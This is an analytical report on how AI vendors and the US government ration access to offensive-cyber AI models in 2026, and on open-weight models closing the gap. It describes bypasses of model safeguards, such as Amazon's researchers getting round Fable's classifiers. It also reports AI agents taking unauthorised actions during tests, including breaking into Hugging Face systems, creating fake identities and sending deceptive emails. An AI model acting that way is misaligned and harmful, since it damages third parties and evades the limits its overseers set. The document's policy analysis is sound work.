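Two barriers limit ordinary customers' access to a model's offensive capability. Software around the model screens requests and can block them before the model answers, and the model may also refuse because its maker trained it to. For the most dangerous requests, removing the screening alone makes little difference. In OpenAI's test of advanced attack requests, turning it off raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. Vetted customers got a much higher rate from GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model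 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled a request for a tool that would get past a Mac's password protection and decrypt the browser's cookies. OpenAI therefore controls access to the most dangerous capability mainly by deciding who may use the separate model.

### From a short list to an application form

OpenAI began piloting its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Anthropic initially gave access to a much smaller group. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that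 maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

OpenAI presented its approach as more open. Later in April, it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But the first users of OpenAI's least restricted model were also a small, vetted group. The first participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were mostly large banks and technology companies, and included five of Glasswing's eleven launch partners. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for security grants, some of which went to smaller specialist firms.

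Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but a town hospital could never qualify. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such capabilities, which about 200 organisations had at the time.

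Anthropic did not yet have a formal programme for deciding who else could use its newest Mythos model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access behind the scenes. Some British machine exporters once relied on connections at the Board of Trade in much the same way.

In August both companies widened access. OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for attacks that the target's owner has authorised. Anthropic began to let business customers have Mythos scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, without giving them direct access to the model. They can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less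 risky than direct access, because a malicious customer can't steer the model. The protection is incomplete, since a detailed report of a flaw in widely used open-source code would also help an attacker, and anyone can copy such code into their own project.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for its less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why security workers need to apply at all: the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". The new programme has three tiers, with these terms:

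| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
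| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access is mostly an identity check. Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and accept the terms. An organisation must also attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let programs reach the model) at least every seven days. The login rules become stricter on 15 December.

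An organisation seeking Red Team Access must attest to much more, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network connections. It must then show that it does this kind of work. A testing firm can do so with one item from Anthropic's list, such as CREST or CHECK accreditation, full membership of an international forum for incident response teams, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

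A company's in-house team has to meet more requirements. It has to document the company's security programme, name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of skill, which can be certificates such as the OSCP, published work or a redacted test report.

Anthropic thus relies on other bodies for much of its vetting, which saves it work but exposes it to their weaknesses. A leaked exam or a lenient accreditor could now help someone get access to an AI model as well as a testing contract. A CVE credit is decent evidence of skill and of willingness to report a flaw, but AI tools are probably making these credits easier to earn. The background checks might reveal more about character, but Anthropic's rules don't set a standard for them.

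Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as flight software or interbank transfers, and must list the work that Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The programme's rules do not name the government agency involved or specify who decides if the two disagree, which could matter a great deal to a foreign bank that wants to test its own payment systems.

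The caps on users keep a single approval from spreading through a large company. An organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds it, everyone there loses the extra access until the number of users is back within the limit.

Every tier bans the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last ban only stops people who state their intent, so Anthropic also has to look for suspicious patterns in what users do, and normally requires participants to let it retain their data for this purpose.

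Organisations already exempt from data retention on Anthropic's strongest models can also use the programme internally without any retention. A bank, for example, has good reason not to want a vendor storing details of flaws the bank hasn't fixed. But Anthropic then loses part of its advantage as a supervisor, because it can't review past requests when something looks wrong. It plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which may be a better compromise.

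An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. A refused applicant can only reapply, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic alone decides whether to narrow or withdraw access later.

### A small firm and an independent researcher

Suppose a penetration testing firm has two testers, both with the OSCP. It has no CREST accreditation and has never been named in a CVE entry, so it must use Anthropic's route for smaller firms. That route requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. The firm also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

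An administrator applies from the firm's business account, giving its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to the security controls. The firm probably receives Defense Access within a few days. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

By default, approval covers only the firm's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. To test clients' systems, which is its business, the firm has to register its service for separate approval. It explains who will operate the model and what clients will receive, and names a company officer who signs off. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may never prompt the model or see its raw output. This second review takes about a week. If everything goes to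 plan, the firm can use the model on a client's network about three weeks after it first applied. If it starts sooner, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

Requiring separate approval before a firm lets its clients prompt the model makes sense, because the firm would otherwise be giving them access that Anthropic had never considered. The rule requiring two certified testers is harder to defend. A one-person company with twenty years' experience can't meet it, though it could qualify through the main route with a single recent CVE credit in the company's name. A firm with only two certified testers would also lose the evidence that got it approved if one of them resigned.

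An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. Applicants need a paid account and a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back in two days. Defense Access lets them analyse malware and confirm that a flaw is real, but penetration testing and writing exploits require the Red Team tier. This boundary is awkward for bug bounty hunters, because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to confirm it.

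Anthropic may reasonably think an organisation is easier to hold to account than a person working alone, because it has staff who might notice misuse and a business to lose. But registering a company is cheap in many places, and GAO's investigators obtained a genuine licence for radioactive material using a company that existed only on paper. Requiring a year-old registration and a client reference slows this down, but a patient criminal group could probably still do it.

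### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind

OpenAI publishes much less about the evidence it wants. According to its overview of Daybreak, the company considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion could favour a maintainer of important free software or, just as easily, a large, famous company. Applicants can't tell in advance which certificates or references would be enough.

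OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that a business first fills in a form. Persona, an identity-checking company, then contacts the business to verify it, and OpenAI decides whether it qualifies for Blue access, Red access or both. A customer with Red access can use GPT-5.6 Cyber but needs another approval for GPT-6 Cyber. By default, programs can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has registered, so someone with a stolen key would normally also have to get inside the customer's network.

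Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red access as an exception. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for an account, prove their identity and register a physical security key, which is a sensible protection against stolen passwords.

Blue users get fewer refusals only on some models. OpenAI keeps its normal safeguards for Blue users on its newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and relaxes them only for Red users. An independent researcher therefore has to choose between the strongest model available and one that refuses less.

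The two-person testing firm would have trouble here too. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it bars them from using ordinary Daybreak access for security services they offer to others. It directs firms with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme.

When OpenAI turns down an individual, its support staff can't overrule the decision or reveal details of the checks behind it. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed explanation would help fraudsters improve their applications, but it also makes it hard for honest applicants to correct a mistake. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI apologises for a fault in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual Blue users. They had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting their access back. Daybreak is also unavailable in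 some regions.

According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Google first offered a relatively cheap model for finding and repairing flaws, and has since begun giving vetted defenders its far more capable Gemini 4 Argon without the usual cyber safeguards.

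Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that Google checks an organisation's security history and its "record of ethical operations". Past conduct predicts misuse better than an exam result does, though Google doesn't define what counts as ethical. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. They may give access only to internal security staff, must track how those staff use it, and may not share or resell access.

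### What the vendors gain

All three companies sell to the people they vet. Axios pointed out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from criminals. The price of Mythos has also fallen. In April, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, once partners had used up their free credits. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40. Lower prices help small firms, but they also suggest that Mythos is becoming an ordinary commercial product, and Anthropic loses a customer each time it refuses an applicant.

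Like Fortra, these companies have a reason to be careful, because an attack by an approved customer would badly damage their reputation. The carmakers' temptation to exclude rivals may matter just as much here. Anthropic sells its own code-scanning service, Claude Security, and does not yet allow approved customers to build products that let their users prompt its restricted models. There is a good safety reason for this rule, but it also limits what competing security companies can sell. Nobody outside Anthropic reviews whether the rule is stricter than safety requires.

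### Flaws found and work blocked

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 have so far been rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times greater.

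A flaw that defenders have found but not repaired still leaves users exposed. TNW (2026) reported that Glasswing had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that repairs could not keep pace. Six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026), which had reason to advertise the project's success, wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Choosing trustworthy users for the model evidently did not ensure that they, or the volunteers who maintain much of the affected software, had time to fix the flaws it found.

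OpenAI has published larger figures for repairs. TestingCatalog reported in June that people had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and that the tool had automatically detected over 500,000 more repairs. But Codex Security is a scanning product that OpenAI had used on more than 30,000 codebases, so these figures are weak evidence of what the vetted users of its Cyber models achieved.

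Safeguards hinder honest users, though the extent is harder to measure, and even vetted defenders have had requests refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had restricted to approved users, completed only 57.3 per cent of the advanced requests in the company's test, and security researchers complained. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block work their tier allows.

Waiting also carries risks, because attackers can use the same months. In June, only about 30 partners had the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to CyberMaterial. Defenders with access could also lose it suddenly. Cyber Security News reported that all Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 on 12 June, when Anthropic suspended it in response to the US government's order.

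Outsiders can't calculate how often any of this happens, because the guides that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their programmes give no figures for how many people applied, how many the company refused or how many later lost access. The guides also give no figures for honest requests blocked by mistake, stolen accounts or approved users who later misused a model. ATF and even NSO have published some totals of this kind, and the AI companies could do the same without helping attackers.

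### Attacks during the companies' own tests

Vetting customers does not prevent harm that the vendor itself causes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations during AI companies' own tests. In one security test, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. No customer had asked them to do this, so identity checks and certificates could not have prevented it.

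OpenAI said neither GPT-5.6-Cyber nor Astra had played any part in the attack. When it concluded in August that Astra might have Critical capabilities, it introduced isolated test environments, tightened limits on network access, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

These are sensible precautions, but OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided which of its own projects met them, whereas a quarry company needs outside approval for its dynamite store.

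## How governments entered the decision in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no federal law required an AI company to get outside approval before releasing a model that could attack software. Within three months the Trump administration had gained a large say over who could use the strongest models, mainly through private talks with individual companies and letters to them. In August it added a testing scheme whose rules it decided not to publish.

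### The April objection and the June order

In late April Anthropic was planning to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies and organisations. This would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official had confirmed that the White House opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

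If the Journal was right, the government was acting partly as a customer protecting its supply. It also had a security reason to hesitate, because a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Nobody publicly cited a legal power to block the expansion, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice as many as in the disputed plan.

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI the same day. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer released it to anyone else. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),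 an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of a model's ability to attack software and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence. The order also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

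Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic had mostly passed over organisations of this size in its early selection, which left a gap for the government to fill. But CISA, the department's cyberdefence agency, was hardly ready to help. In *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 17 June that CISA had received full access to Mythos Preview only about a week earlier, and that the White House had not yet set clear limits on how the agency should use it.

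### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of Fable's launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

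Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. An Anthropic source told Axios that on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat", which it would not describe. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said instead that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and had acted reluctantly after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

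That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Even the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, was affected, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

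Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, an export regulation, lets BIS, the department's licensing bureau, tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

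Nobody had used these powers on an AI model before, and they were poorly suited to one. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. In addition, a customer who sends Fable a request receives only an answer, never the model's files, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

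The government might reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites an existing rule that weakens this argument. When a company in the United States gives a foreign employee a finished program, the law does not treat this as an export, even though a skilled engineer could, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

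On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which probably gave the customer most of what it had sued for.

### The disputed bypass and Anthropic's concessions

Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers, which screen requests and answers, to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered this a breach of only this safety margin. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

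Outside experts agreed with this conclusion, in which Anthropic had an obvious interest. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had worked on the 2017 export exemptions, read the report and said the researchers had asked Fable the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. She told a reporter for *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* that Anthropic was not paying her. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models.

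The government's evidence is harder to judge. A White House spokesperson called the bypass "very serious" but said the details were classified. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If the suspicion was correct, and the group had got much more out of Fable than Amazon did, officials had good reason to act within hours.

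On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to about 100 approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed off for longer, even though it had stronger safeguards. A plausible reason is that Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos, while anyone could sign up for Fable and try to get round its safeguards.

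The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised to let government testers test its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to warn officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

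Anthropic never accepted that the bypass justified a recall. But on the day of the directive, it conceded the more important point that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 Sol before launching it. On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the model would go only to a small group of trusted partners at first, at the government's request. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that officials had individually approved the roughly 20 partners.

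OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the same announcement, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad. OpenAI had rated Sol below its "Critical" level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and parts of exploits but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

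The administration approved a general release 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026). Defenders without approval had to wait while about 20 companies used the model, though the delay was short for a new product. OpenAI had no published rule setting out what would satisfy the reviewers or how long they could take. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was choosing users company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

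Cooperation was voluntary, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they did not follow the path in Trump's order, S&P Global (2026) reported. A company that can lose its main product overnight will probably not treat the government's review as optional.

### The August framework

The administration had finished its testing framework by 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it briefed selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only companies chosen by the White House would learn the details.

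Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers were to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would review them.

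During the review, a developer would reportedly have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it in detail and limit its employees' use of it. These measures could help prevent incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an OpenAI test.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry officials in Washington. The government could do little to recall a model that people had already downloaded, so it has the most leverage over companies that host their own models. Smaller American developers disagree about what the exclusion means for them. They would escape the review, but customers might prefer closed models, seeing them as government-approved. Firms that were not briefed may also stay out of the framework because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White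 House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

The NSA took a key role in the tests. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Few organisations know more about serious computer attacks, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it may want to use the capabilities it is testing.

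Places on the trusted partner list became valuable because members get the strongest models before their competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. Organisations that had lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos now also had to work out whom to approach in Washington. From October the government also helped review applications for Anthropic's highest access tier.

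### Allies and foreign companies

Trump's order does not mention allied governments, NATO or ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Any of them would have to become a trusted partner to benefit from early access. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

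When access to Mythos was partially restored in June, only American organisations regained it. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over access for its international Glasswing partners. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos again before engineers at a bank in Paris could, which makes little sense if the danger was users' nationality.

Foreign users of Fable had been cut off just as suddenly. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Several European politicians called for models under their own countries' control, which would reduce the US government's power to restrict access.

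The European Union has its own powers over advanced models, set out publicly in its AI Act. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk. The office must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons for requesting access. A developer that refuses can face a fine, which the EU's highest court can review.

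RUSI regards this published legal basis as the main difference from the American scheme, whose criteria outsiders cannot see. The European powers let officials inspect a model but do not entitle a European hospital to use it. RUSI also reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it regulates them.

### The case for secrecy

The US government had good reasons to get involved. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results support this. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who doubted the directive's legal basis, still thought public evidence supported the concern about foreign military intelligence. The government can also search secret intelligence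 files and restrict every seller at once, which no vendor can do.

Keeping the tests secret is also reasonable. If the NSA published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which attacks American agencies find hard to stop.

But this doesn't justify hiding the rules for becoming a trusted partner. Anthropic publishes which documents and security controls it expects from applicants, and a hospital that knew the government's requirements could prepare to meet them without helping any attacker. Trump's order classified the tests but not the wider framework, so officials kept the framework private by choice. One told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

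Government testing has its own dangers. In July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building new network controls and live monitoring. A government that tests dangerous models needs outside checks on its precautions, just as the companies do.

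### Reasons, appeals and political favour

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). It asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted and who would make that decision. An applicant for an explosives permit can find answers to similar questions in published regulations.

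When the House committee asked Kessler about Amazon's warning, he answered that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. He also said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. The directive therefore needed less formal review than an ordinary export licence, although it took a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

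Anthropic had no clear route of appeal. Trump's order creates no rights, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which courts usually review federal agencies. A customer could still argue that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave him, as the one customer who sued did. But if Lutnick had removed an approved organisation from his list, it would have had no right to a hearing first, whereas the holder of an explosives permit can ask for one and then go to a federal court.

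There were also reasons to suspect political motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". A federal judge blocked parts of that designation in March, and the government appealed. Sacks, who had often clashed with Anthropic, denied that the dispute was connected to the June directive. His denial has some support, since the administration also delayed a model from OpenAI, with which it was on better terms.

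Personal relations still seem to have affected the outcome. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the talks went more smoothly because Amodei took a hands-off role and other executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, dealt with officials. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Trump had suggested that the government might own part of leading AI companies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) pointed out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed Anthropic's share sale.

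None of this proves that officials rewarded friends or punished enemies. But a company left off the trusted partner list would find it hard to tell whether it had failed a security requirement or displeased an official. In August 2026 the public did not know who was on the American list. Britain's Board of Trade also showed favouritism, but by 1843 it could report how many machine exporters it had refused.

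## What restriction achieves when a capability can be copied or replaced

A refusal from an AI company or a government matters only while the person refused can't get a similar capability elsewhere. For offensive AI that period has been short. In 2026 the best open-weight models were usually four to seven months behind the best restricted ones, so restricting a model mainly gives defenders time to fix the flaws that these models can find.

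### How AI differs from locks and explosives

A burglar who buys lockpicks still has to learn to use them, but a hosted AI model does much of the work, so its user does not need to learn the skill. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI as an attacker by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes models carrying out much of an intrusion while people step in only at critical decisions.

An approved AI customer can run many copies of a model at once, so one mistaken approval could lead to thousands of attacks. An error rate that is tolerable for licensing locksmiths may therefore be far too high for approving AI customers.

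The vendor also has much more control after approval. It can log every request and cut off a customer immediately. A guild could expel a master, but he kept his skill, and a seller of explosives can't take back a delivery by closing an account. A banned AI customer loses the capability and keeps only what the model has already produced, though a single working exploit may be all the customer wanted.

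Publishing a model's files permanently ends its developer's control over how it is used. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the files can often easily undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Emigrating artisans spread restricted skills, and pirated copies of Cobalt Strike spread a restricted product, but a rival's open-weight model can replace a restricted one without anyone leaking or stealing anything.

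### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026, AISI measured the gap between open and restricted models by checking which older restricted models the new open ones matched. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

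None of the open models that AISI tested in July matched the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. In a joint British and American government test the same month, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Two months later the difference was much smaller. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.ai's next model could build complete, sophisticated exploits by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do. Simple techniques got round its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and other testers were less impressed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries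 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

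In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a few vetted organisations in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's files in November.

AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, but danger can grow substantially even when the gap stays the same, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into the target. In July, a model six months behind could not do what had made Mythos Preview alarming, but by November an open model could.

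Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing hacking-related material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 per cent of the company's tasks in exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so the cuts kept Moonshot from raising the highest score among open models but did not make its own model harmless.

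Cost is unlikely to keep attackers away from these substitutes. AISI estimated that, at the prices developers advertised in July, a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older Claude model it matched.

### Who can use the substitutes

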